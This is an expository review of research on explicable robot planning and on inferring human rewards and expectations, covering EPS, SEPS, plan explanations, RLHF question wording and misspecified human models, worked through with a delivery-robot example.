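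The task-only agent steered into the other lane at once. The expectations-only agent braked, stayed in its lane and came dangerously close to the car in front. The EPS agent braked first and then changed lanes. New participants, who knew the road was sleety, rated all three on a scale from 1 to 10, and 11 gave valid responses.

| Agent | Mean rating | Standard deviation | Average task return |
|---|---|---|---|
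| EPS | 7.6 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Expectations only | 5.9 | 2.2 | 9.6 |
| Task reward only | 5.0 | 2.3 | 11.9 |

An analysis of variance found a significant difference among the three agents' ratings (p = 0.037). But each person rated all three agents, and the test treats the 33 ratings as if they came from 33 people. A repeated-measures test would have accounted for some people giving higher ratings than others. It could have given stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how each person's ratings were correlated.

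The overall test also doesn't show which agents differed. A simple comparison based on the published averages, treating the ratings as independent, separates EPS from the task-only agent (t ≈ 2.6) but not clearly from the expectations-only agent (t ≈ 1.7). A clear difference from the expectations-only agent would be needed to show that people prefer a compromise to a car that simply does what they expect.

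Gong and Zhang take the low rating for immediate steering as further evidence that people misjudge braking on sleet. Raters may also have disliked a sudden swerve for its own sake, since the task reward covered only four aspects of driving. According to the appendix, participants in the training phase also chose the behaviour they preferred from each pair, but the derivation of u requires the one they found more expected. The two can differ, since someone may expect a car to brake but prefer that it steer.

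### Limits instead of a weight

A single weight gives no assurance that the robot will do its task well or safely. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, replace it with limits. Their method, SEPS, looks for the policy that maximises the average total of u, subject to

average total task reward ≥ d₀

average total safety cost ≤ d₁

with a further limit for any other kind of safety cost. A designer can say what return is acceptable more easily than how many points of reward a unit of D is worth. If the delivery robot's owner sets d₀ at 6.5, the dry route qualifies and the robot takes it.

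SEPS leaves out both entropy terms, so the penalty on randomness in u no longer cancels. Suppose the owner correctly thinks that a road is open half the time. The log T_H part of u still averages −0.69 there, which counts against that road under SEPS even though neither outcome would surprise her much. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that their objective favours a narrower range of behaviour than the original.

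SEPS was tested in two simulated tasks and with a robot arm. In the first task, an agent had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The simulated user didn't know about the hazards but thought some boxes were fragile. A task-only agent pushed a box out of its way. EPS and an expectations-only agent avoided the boxes but drove through the hazards, while SEPS avoided both. EPS was at a disadvantage in this comparison because its reward contained no penalty for hazards.

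In the second task, the user expected the agent to press two buttons before going to the goal. The agent pressed both when there was no floor on task reward, but with the floor it pressed only the nearer one, because the detour to the other would have taken task reward below the floor.

The robot arm had to pass a cup to someone laying a table. The person expected to receive the cup close by, but a glass stood in the way. An arm that only followed the expectation knocked the glass over. An arm using SEPS gently pushed the glass aside and put the cup where the person expected it. In all three tests, Hanni and colleagues assumed that the robot already had u, and they report no ratings from people.

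The underlying algorithm is designed to keep the agent within the limits during training as well as afterwards. Each update changes the policy only slightly, and if an approximation error takes the agent past a limit, the next update prioritizes bringing it back within that limit. But the limits apply to averages. An agent that incurs a safety cost of 25 on one trip in ten and none on the others satisfies a limit of 2.5. If the delivery robot's owner sets d₀ at 7.5, the robot can comply by taking each route half the time, so it surprises her every other day. The limits may also conflict, so that no policy satisfies them all.

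### Explaining the difference

A robot can try to change the person's model instead of its own plan. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's model that brings the robot's plan closer to the best plan in that model. An explanation is complete if the robot's plan becomes the best one.

One example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. A person who doesn't know this sees the robot pick up a block, tuck its arm and drive off, and thinks the tucking was a waste of time. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the shortest complete explanation is that Fetch can't move unless its arm is tucked.

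Later information can undo this explanation. If she learns that the torso must also be low, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, she will expect a separate crouching action and the plan will puzzle her again. An explanation that no further correction can undo must include both that moving requires a low torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. Chakraborti and colleagues call such explanations monotonic.

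Explanations can be much shorter than a full list of differences. In four block-stacking problems where the two models differed in ten places, the shortest complete explanations contained two or three corrections, and the shortest monotonic ones contained three to five. Finding them is slow because the program may have to check many combinations of corrections. In one problem, the search for a complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

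The method assumes that the robot knows the person's model and that the person plans as well as the robot does. It therefore suits the owner who misjudges the ice, but not the one who knows the risk and gives it too much weight. The third owner wrongly assumes that the robot shares her dislike of the route past the school. Correcting her belief would teach her to expect the robot there, but she still wouldn't want it there, so her robot needs a different reward function.

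Every correction must also agree with the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, a planner could choose explanations that its own model contradicts. The rule prevents such lies, but an explanation can still be wrong because the robot's model may be wrong. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) connects this to trust. Someone who trusts the robot too little may conclude from an explanation that the robot has misunderstood the task, while someone who trusts it too much may accept a correction she should reject.

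A 2018 study by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested such explanations on people in a simulated search and rescue mission. First, 22 participants explained a robot's routes to a teammate with an outdated map. Most marked every difference between the maps, but when asked to give as little information as possible, most gave the shortest complete explanation. People therefore also arrive at the kind of explanation that the algorithm produces, at least when asked to be brief.

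Another 27 participants then played the commander with the outdated map. They judged whether each route was the best available and could ask for corrections to the map. Those who asked usually judged correctly. The study didn't test whether people accept corrections to their beliefs about what a robot's actions do. Those beliefs may be harder to change than a map.

In the second experiment, the robot's best routes had an average plan cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections on average, while routes that matched the commander's expectations had an average cost of 16 and needed none. Intermediate routes had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. The averages come from partly different maps, so the ratios are only approximate. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) had proposed a planner that finds such compromises by weighing the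 cost of a plan against the cost of explaining it.

People sometimes want an explanation even when an agent does what they expect. Participants asked for one about a third of the time when the route was the best on their own map. The scoring encouraged this, because a correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20 and asking for an explanation lost 5. Asking was therefore worthwhile if the explanation raised the chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points. Chakraborti and colleagues also see these requests as a sign that people find it hard to work out the best route.

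### Changing the question

Designers of a machine that learns from people's judgements can try to change how people make those judgements. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tried to make people's comparisons fit the formula that the learning program assumes, without changing what people want. Participants learned a delivery game in which each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and the destination added 50. They then compared short clips of a vehicle's route.

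In one experiment, some participants were meant to compare the points earned within each clip, as in the partial-return model, and others were meant to compare how far the decisions in each clip fell short of the best possible ones, as in the regret model. Displaying the relevant number next to each clip moved people's answers significantly towards the intended model (p < 0.01 for both, with about 40 people per group). This wouldn't work in practice, because calculating those numbers requires the reward function that the program is supposed to learn.

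Training people to calculate partial return or regret themselves also worked for both models. When they moved on to a different game, only the partial-return training still had a significant effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired people out, and note that untrained participants' answers were already fairly close to the regret model.

The easiest change was to reword the question. The last row of the table comes from a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, so a good decision could turn out badly.

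| Question | Intended basis for the answer | Effect compared with "Which path do you prefer?" |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Points within the clip | Small shift towards it (p < 0.05) |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | No significant shift |
| "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Points within the clip plus prospects at its end | No significant shift towards it, but a significant one towards regret |

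Each group in the training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people. The tests also appear to treat each answer as independent, although answers from the same person are likely to be similar, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

Answers that fit a model better don't always lead to better learned rewards. In the original game, training people to use partial return made their answers fit that model much better, but the reward functions learned from those answers produced good behaviour less often than those learned from untrained people's answers. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards under the partial-return model.

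All the participants had learned the game's true rewards and dynamics, so the study doesn't show what happens when people have false beliefs. The delivery robot example suggests that the question's wording could then matter a great deal, because the owner who misjudges the ice brings her mistake into the data mainly when she is asked about decisions. If she considers only the outcomes of two completed deliveries, she prefers the icy route with probability 0.88, as before. If she considers the quality of the decision, she uses her believed risk, and the probability falls to 0.05.

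EPS asks a person which clip is more expected in order to record her mistaken expectation, because the robot has to predict her surprise. A program shouldn't treat the same answers as evidence of what she wants. Designers also have to be careful about what they show people before asking, since it can change people's beliefs about the agent, as the crash video may have done in the driving study by Dandekar and colleagues.

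### Leaving a false belief in place

A robot that always meets a person's false expectation gives them no chance to find out that it is false. If the delivery robot always takes the dry route, its owner never sees it cross the ice, and the robot loses 1 point on every icy day. An explanation that took up 3 points' worth of her attention would make up for that loss after three icy days if she believed it.

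Meeting the expectation could even strengthen the belief. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and assumes that the robot knows which. At β = 1, she would expect it to take the dry route with probability 0.27 if the risk is 0.1 and 0.95 if it is 0.5. After she sees it take the dry route once, the probability she gives to the higher risk should rise from 0.5 to 0.78, and after a second dry trip it should rise to 0.93. She is reasoning correctly from what she sees, but the robot took the dry route only to match her expectation.

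Gong and Zhang assume that the person's beliefs don't easily change as she watches the agent. They consider this reasonable for biases that come from how people think, but concede that a belief based on missing information may change and needs monitoring. The objection is much weaker when a belief is fixed, because neither an explanation nor a demonstration would change the belief. But the sleet study doesn't show that beliefs about braking are fixed, because it didn't test whether seeing the car slide would change participants' minds.

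An agent that defies an expectation can teach people something without explaining itself. In the search and rescue study, some participants explaining a route left out corrections that their teammate could infer from the route's success. A commander who sees a robot drive through a corridor that her map shows as blocked can conclude that the corridor is clear. Similarly, an observer who watches the EPS agent cross the ice in the third navigation task has reason to revise her belief. In the fourth task, she sees the agent take the sandy road, so she learns nothing new about ice.

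Surprises can also make her lose trust in the robot before she has learned anything from them. In *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021), the robot chooses at each encounter among its best plan, an explicable plan and a compromise, taking into account how the choice may change the person's trust. Under the model's assumptions, she becomes more likely to lose trust the further the robot's behaviour is from what she expected, but her trust can also grow if she doesn't watch and later finds that the robot has reached its goal. The robot may be able to use that kind of trust to deliver the parcels over the ice without changing what she believes about the ice.

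More recent work tracks the person's beliefs while the robot acts. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) notes that people keep adapting to a robot over repeated encounters, so a planner that considers only the current encounter performs worse as their perceptions drift. Its controller estimates the person's changing belief and weighs the long-term influence a robot gains by being unpredictable against the trust it loses. In a user study, people trusted this controller significantly more than controllers designed only for influence, and it avoided the loss in task performance that came with controllers designed only for trust.

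EPS would need something similar to decide when a surprise is worth its drawbacks. Gong and Zhang write that using EPS in the real world would require a way to explain to users why the agent has ignored their preferences. For the delivery robot, the best time to correct the owner's expectation may be a day when it has no parcel, because she can then watch it cross the ice without worrying about the delivery.

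## Is it justified to ignore bias in how people compute?

Researchers who model people's expectations of robots often leave out both computational bias in the person and the ability that the person attributes to the robot. In Explicable Policy Search (EPS), Gong and Zhang assume that people form expectations in a noisily rational way. They admit that cognitive biases make this assumption inaccurate, but defend it as reasonable and common practice, and leave biased computation in people to future work. Mechergui and Sreedharan write that people may often credit a robot with less cognitive capability, but say that they will ignore this.

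The delivery robot's owner can make either error without the other. She may treat a 0.1 risk as 0.25 while knowing exactly how well the robot plans, or weigh every risk correctly but wrongly think the robot plans badly. An argument for ignoring one error may not justify ignoring the other.

There are four arguments for ignoring bias in how people compute: noisy rationality is a common and convenient assumption, people's errors mostly average out, a slightly wrong model of a person does only slight harm, and a program that assumes nothing about how a person computes can't learn anything else about her. Gong and Zhang rely mainly on the first, but the other three would be better reasons if they were true.

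### Convenience

An assumption's popularity is weak evidence that it is true. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) cites research that found detectable differences between human behaviour and behaviour simulated with the standard models. A better argument for the assumption is that its simple formula makes it convenient to use.

Noisy rationality also has an advantage over the even simpler assumption that people always choose optimally. Skalse and Abate prove that a program can tolerate many errors in the assumption of noisy rationality but none in the assumption of perfect optimality.

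### Do the errors average out?

More data removes the error caused by noise but not the error caused by bias. Skalse and Abate consider a program with unlimited data, which knows exactly how often a person takes each action, so any remaining error comes from its model of her. They prove that a program that assumes she is noisily rational still learns a reward function with the right optimal policies if and only if she takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often.

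This condition is fairly easy to meet. An owner who takes the better route 60 per cent of the time in dry weather and 99 per cent of the time in icy weather may not fit any single β, but the program will still learn which routes are best. The owner who overweights the ice does not meet the condition, because she usually takes the worse route. The program therefore learns a reward function that makes this route the better one.

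Even when the condition holds, the program may be right only about the best policies. For it to rank all the others correctly too, the model of the person can be wrong only about the value of β. The guarantee also covers only the environment in which the person acted. If the dynamics change, for instance because the owner fits spiked tyres, the learned reward function may have the wrong optimal policies under any of the standard models, even one that describes the person perfectly.

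A wrong discount factor also breaks the guarantee, which matters because short-sighted people may discount the future more than a program's model of them does. However, Skalse and Abate require the optimal policies to match exactly, and they expect a small error in the discount factor to have a small effect. Enough prior information about the reward function can also remove the problem. For example, if only one step in the task carries any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best.

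Errors might still cancel out across different people and tasks. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies people who overlook options. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she doesn't notice a cheaper one in dull packaging. Her wishes are clear and she chooses sensibly from the options she considers, but a robot that thinks she compared both packets infers that she likes flashy packaging and higher prices.

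Freedman and colleagues prove that such mismatches do no harm on average under certain conditions. Suppose a person considers one set of options, the robot assumes another, and she would choose the same option from both. Swapping the two sets then turns any harm into an equal benefit. If each mismatch is as likely as its reverse, the harms and benefits cancel out. In simulations that met these conditions, a robot that assumed too few options lost an average of 0.04 points compared with one that knew the options the person considered, and a robot that assumed too many gained 0.04.

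A bias makes one mismatch more common than its reverse. A shopper who always overlooks dull packaging will never notice the dull packet and miss the bright one, so no opposite case offsets the robot's mistake. Her choice also fails the other condition, because she would have chosen the dull, cheaper packet if she had seen it.

### When the program learns the opposite

The worst mismatches make a program infer the opposite of what someone wants. Suppose the delivery robot's owner drives it herself and wants short trips, so her reward function subtracts 1 for each minute. She knows of only two routes, which take 10 and 12 minutes, and chooses the shorter one. The table gives the probability of that choice at β = 1 for three possible reward functions, depending on which routes the program assumes she considered.

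| Routes the program thinks she considered | She wants short trips | She doesn't mind | She wants long trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 minutes (correct) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 4, 6, 10 and 12 minutes | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 4, 6 and 10 minutes | 0.002 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

Given the correct routes, the program infers that she most likely wants short trips. If it adds the two fast routes she has never heard of, her choice looks poor, and the best explanation is that she doesn't care about time. If it also leaves out the 12-minute route, she seems to have picked the slowest route available, so the program infers that she likes long trips.

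Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated grid worlds. When the robot's set left out some of the person's options and included a better one that she had not considered, the robot lost an average of 2.06 points, and 24.7 in the worst case. When its set included all her options and the better one, the average loss was 0.23. The median loss was zero in both conditions, so most mismatches did no harm, but a few caused large losses. Each condition had only 24 simulated cases, with randomly chosen options, so we can't infer from the averages how often real people's oversights would cause such losses.

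Freedman and colleagues also tried a more realistic bias. A simulated person thought that every demonstration had to end at the goal, though avoiding the lava would have been worth more to her than reaching the goal. She gave a long demonstration that crossed some lava. The robot assumed that she had considered staying away from the goal, so it learned a very inaccurate reward function. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming that people considered many options. In the table, the robot would then believe that the owner doesn't mind, instead of believing the opposite of the truth, which is still wrong but less harmful.

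### Do small errors do small harm?

The overlooked routes and the overweighted ice are both more than small departures from noisy rationality. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study what happens when the model of a person is nearly right. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, and the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between its parameters and the true ones.

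In the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the inference very inaccurate. Hong and colleagues consider continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any recorded data, they construct a person who acts almost exactly as the model assumes, except that if her reward parameters have a particular value, she strongly favours tiny ranges of actions around the recorded ones. The ranges are so narrow that they hardly affect the divergence, but they contain all the data, so the program can infer parameters far from the true ones. This requires a person whose bias happens to match the data, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

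They also prove a more reassuring result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The average divergence covers the states that the person visits, and c measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the reward parameters move away from their best-fitting values. With plenty of data, the reasoning is short:

1. If the program used the true reward, its model would miss the person's behaviour by the average divergence.
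2. No other reward can do better than a perfect fit, so switching to another reward can improve the fit by at most that amount.
3. Moving a distance x away from the best-fitting reward worsens the fit by at least cx²/2.
4. The true reward therefore can't be further from the best-fitting one than the formula allows.

In the delivery robot example, suppose the program is given the owner's whole reward function except whether she attaches an extra penalty to the icy route. If she treats the 0.1 risk as 0.11, the program infers a penalty of 0.1. The icy route then scores 7.9 and the dry one 7, so the robot still takes the right route. If she treats the risk as 0.25, the program infers a penalty of 1.5 and the robot takes the wrong route.

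The third step requires an assumption called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that a person's choices respond steadily to changes in the reward. Hong and colleagues give a simple example where it fails. In a grid of nine squares, going up is the best action when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so seeing a person go up supports two separate ranges of values. Even when the assumption holds, if a person chooses almost deterministically, many different rewards explain their choices about equally well. This makes c close to zero, so the formula allows large errors.

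Hong and colleagues derive a separate limit on the divergence that short-sightedness can cause, but it is very loose. One of their grid worlds has five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. For a person with a discount factor of 0.9, their formula gives a limit of 1,200, but the squared error in the reward can't exceed 9 because the program considers only values from 1 to 4.

Their experiments are therefore better evidence than the formulas. They simulated people who underestimated how often they would slip, were short-sighted or were still learning the task. In each case, when the divergence was small, so was the error in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate their combined play. They blended this imitation with a near-optimal player in different proportions and used each blend as the model of the person.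 The larger the imitation's share of the blend, the more accurately they could infer where the player was trying to land.

This last test was easier than the real problem. Each blend moved the model directly towards the behaviour it was meant to explain, whereas a new theory of human planning may be more accurate in some situations and less accurate in others. The program also had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. Because Hong and colleagues combined the ten players, the test didn't show how the program would handle differences between them.

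Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. Their analysis suggests that a very mild error in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and for not making clear whether log-concavity usually holds.

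The two papers also measure error differently. One uses squared distance, which can be large when every reward is doubled, even though doubling changes no decision. Squared distance is also small between two reward functions with tiny values and opposite signs, although they lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate use a distance that ignores scale and is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

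Suppose an owner values the dry route 0.02 above the icy one, so at β = 1 she takes it 50.5 per cent of the time. If a slight bias lowers this to 49.5 per cent, the program infers that she prefers the icy route. The squared error is tiny, but by Skalse and Abate's measure the error is as large as possible. If she is almost indifferent, the mistake hardly matters. But she would make the same choices if she valued the dry route 2 points higher and β were 0.01, and then following the wrong preference would lose her 2 points a trip. Which description is right can't be determined from her choices alone, so a small squared error can't be assumed harmless unless β is known.

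Small errors therefore do little harm in some problems, but we can't assume this in general. Measured biases are also not always small, as the cup-stacking study by Kwon and colleagues showed. In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, wrongly assuming noisy rationality impaired the program's inferences far more than biases it knew about.

### Is there an alternative?

Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result seems to support ignoring computational bias. It implies that a program has to assume something about how a person computes, and noisy rationality is at least a definite assumption.

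But the result isn't a reason to prefer noisy rationality over other specific assumptions. A program could just as well assume that people overweight small risks by a certain amount, or plan only four steps ahead. Either would rule out the strange explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, and might be closer to the truth.

The program could also try to learn the bias from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues proposed this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using demonstrations from several similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues' summary, the paper concludes that this is difficult without prior knowledge. That is a good reason not to expect a program to discover people's biases unaided, but a weaker reason to ignore biases that psychologists have already described, since those descriptions are prior knowledge.

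A modest alternative is to repeat the inference with a few plausible kinds of bias and see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose the owner takes the dry route 62 per cent of the time. At β = 1, a program that assumes noisy rationality infers an extra penalty of 1.5 on the icy route. One that assumes she treats a 0.1 risk as 0.25 infers no extra penalty.

| Situation | Best route if she is noisily rational | Best route if she overweights the risk |
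|---|---|---|
| Icy day, ordinary tyres | Dry (7 against 6.5) | Icy (8 against 7) |
| Icy day, spiked tyres | Icy (7.5 against 7) | Icy (9 against 7) |

With spiked tyres, the robot can take the icy route without knowing which explanation is right, but with ordinary tyres it should first ask the owner or look for better evidence. The comparison shows when a decision depends on assuming noisy rationality, though it can't detect a bias that nobody thought to include.

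### Predicting people and learning what they want

Whether a wrong model of computation matters also depends on what the model is used for. Skalse and Abate describe two uses of inverse reinforcement learning. One is to imitate a person, and any reward function that helps with this will do, even if it doesn't match her intentions. The other is to find out what she wants, which requires the right reward function.

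The same distinction applies to expectations. EPS only has to predict what people expect, and its surrogate reward function can do that regardless of why they expect it.

So EPS depends little on the assumption that Gong and Zhang defend as common practice. To derive the surrogate, they need the person to have some expected policy and some believed dynamics, but it doesn't matter how she arrived at the policy. They do assume that she is noisily rational when she compares clips, meaning that she usually picks the one she finds more probable. Someone who picks whichever clip is more vivid would give the program misleading data.

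The surrogate has limits besides its difficulties with random outcomes. It adds up a score for each step, and each score depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the owner thinks the robot is equally likely to take either route to the customer, but is sure it will come back the same way. The surrogate can't represent this unless the state includes a record of the outward route.

A surrogate may also fail in unfamiliar situations. The owner who overweights the risk and the owner who dislikes the route past the school give the same answers on icy days, so a surrogate fitted only to those days can't predict how an owner's expectation will change when the ice melts. That requires either examples from days without ice or a correct account of why the owner expects what she does.

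Learning what someone wants is harder than predicting what she will do, because the program has to work backwards from her actions through the computation that produced them. A model that predicts her actions well may still infer her goals badly. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares people who simply do a task with people who do it in a way that teaches a robot what they want. Suppose a robot thinks walking on the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. If it is allowed, a person who is simply going somewhere takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. When the robot sees someone take the pavement, the probability it gives to the grass being forbidden rises to 0.67 if it assumes she is simply going somewhere, and to 1 if it assumes she is teaching.

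Milli and Dragan prove that when a person and a robot share a goal, it is safer for the robot to interpret the person literally than to assume she is teaching. Interpreting a teacher literally never leads to a worse result than interpreting an ordinary person as a teacher. With an ordinary person, a robot that interprets people literally does at least as well as one that expects to be taught, because its interpretation is correct. If the person then starts teaching the literal robot, the result stays the same or improves, since the proof assumes that her teaching never makes things worse.

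They tested this with data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, and the robot had to infer which colours were safe. In half of the conditions, people were simply asked to earn points, and in the other half they were told that a learner would watch their demonstration. As the theory predicts, the robot did worse when it treated ordinary demonstrations as teaching than when it treated teaching as ordinary demonstrations. But even when people were trying to teach, the robot did slightly better if it treated their demonstrations as ordinary, although this difference was not significant.

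One reason for the results with real people may be that some of the teachers didn't behave like teachers. The teaching model fit only 70 per cent of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot built on the teaching model fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This drop was too small to explain those results.

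These findings give some support to simple models. The literal model, which assumes people are noisily rational, worked better than a more sophisticated model that cognitive scientists had fitted to the same kind of behaviour. But teaching is a deliberate strategy, not a computational bias, and the study doesn't show that assuming noisy rationality is equally safe when people overweight risks or plan too few steps ahead.

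Milli and Dragan also prove that one model can predict behaviour better than another but be worse for inferring what people want. We can restate their abstract example with drivers choosing routes. Of three drivers who want speed, two take the motorway and one takes the main road. Of six who want safety, two take the main road and four take back lanes. An accurate model gives exactly these frequencies. A distorted model is right about the drivers who want speed, but predicts that two thirds of those who want safety take the main road.

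The accurate model predicts the trips better. But suppose a program starts by assuming that speed and safety are equally common wishes. When it sees someone on the main road, the accurate model gives each wish a probability of one half, while the distorted model gives safety two thirds. Two of the three drivers on the main road do want safety, so the distorted model gives a higher probability to the drivers' actual wishes, 0.148 against 0.125. (The published calculation gives a lower figure for the distorted model, which would reverse the result, but this appears to be a slip.)

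The distorted model gives better inferences here because its error offsets another one. Twice as many drivers want safety as want speed, and if the program took this into account, the accurate model would do better. But real models are never perfectly accurate, and the one that predicts best may do so by capturing habits that all drivers share, such as avoiding a busy junction, which are no evidence of what a particular driver wants. So Hong and colleagues overstate their result when they say that, under their assumptions, refining the model will steadily improve the inferred reward. Their theorem limits the error in the inferred reward, but that error can still rise within the limit while the model's predictions improve.

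Ignoring computational bias is therefore reasonable when a robot only has to predict what people expect in situations like those it has learned from, but much riskier when it has to learn what they want. Before relying on noisy rationality to infer this, designers need some evidence that people usually prefer the better option in the choices the robot learns from.

### Ignoring what people think of the robot

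The case for ignoring the planning ability that people attribute to a robot is weaker. That is a belief about the robot, like a belief about its tyres. Researchers can ask about it, change it with a demonstration and include it in a model, as Dandekar and colleagues did with the labeller's belief about how often an agent acts at random.

These beliefs are also often wrong. The experiments with language models showed that people both overrate and underrate machines. Mechergui and Sreedharan remark that people may credit robots with less capability, but this covers only underrating. Designers can't correct for both errors by assuming that everyone underrates machines by the same amount.

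Expectation Alignment can represent such beliefs through its planning function, for which Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest using psychologically realistic models. But their main algorithm's guarantee depends on the person expecting an optimal policy.

Suppose the delivery robot's owner knows the roads and the true risk. She doesn't want the robot on the icy route, because it passes a school, but she thinks its route planner is too crude to find that route. She therefore doesn't bother to mention the school, and writes a reward of 10 for arriving, with 1 subtracted for the icy route and 3 for the dry one. The algorithm then goes wrong as follows:

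1. It works out that the icy route is optimal under her reward.
2. It assumes that she expected the robot to take that route, so it doesn't consider that she might have forbidden it.
3. Since every optimal policy uses the icy route, it even lists the road past the school as a place she may want the robot to visit.
4. It finds that the robot can visit every place on this list and avoid all the places she might have forbidden, so it has no reason to ask her anything.

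The robot drives past the school, although both the owner and the algorithm were right about the dynamics. Asking her which route she expected would have exposed the mistake.

A surrogate like the one in EPS can capture the ability a person attributes to the robot as well as her computational bias, because it records only what she expects. But attributed ability may make the surrogate go out of date sooner. A tendency to overweight small risks may affect her judgement of every robot she meets, whereas her opinion of this robot's planning could change after she sees it take one clever shortcut or wrong turn. The program would then need new answers from her.

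No study has yet shown how much worse a robot performs in practice when its designers ignore the ability people attribute to it. For now, the best reason to take this ability into account is that checking it takes little effort. Designers can ask people what they think the robot will do and compare the answers with what it does.

Two errors can also cause harm in combination even if neither would alone. Suppose the owner treats the 0.1 risk of getting stuck as 0.25, and thinks the robot takes a wrong turn one time in ten at the end of the icy route, though it never does. A program that ignores both errors explains her choices with an extra penalty on the icy route.

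| What the owner gets wrong | Value she gives the icy route | Penalty the program infers | Score of the icy route with spiked tyres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overweights the risk | 6.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Underrates the robot | 7.1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Both | 5.75 | 2.25 | 6.75 |

The dry route scores 7. With spiked tyres, the robot would still choose the icy route if she made only one of the mistakes, but if she makes both, it takes the dry route and loses 2 points.
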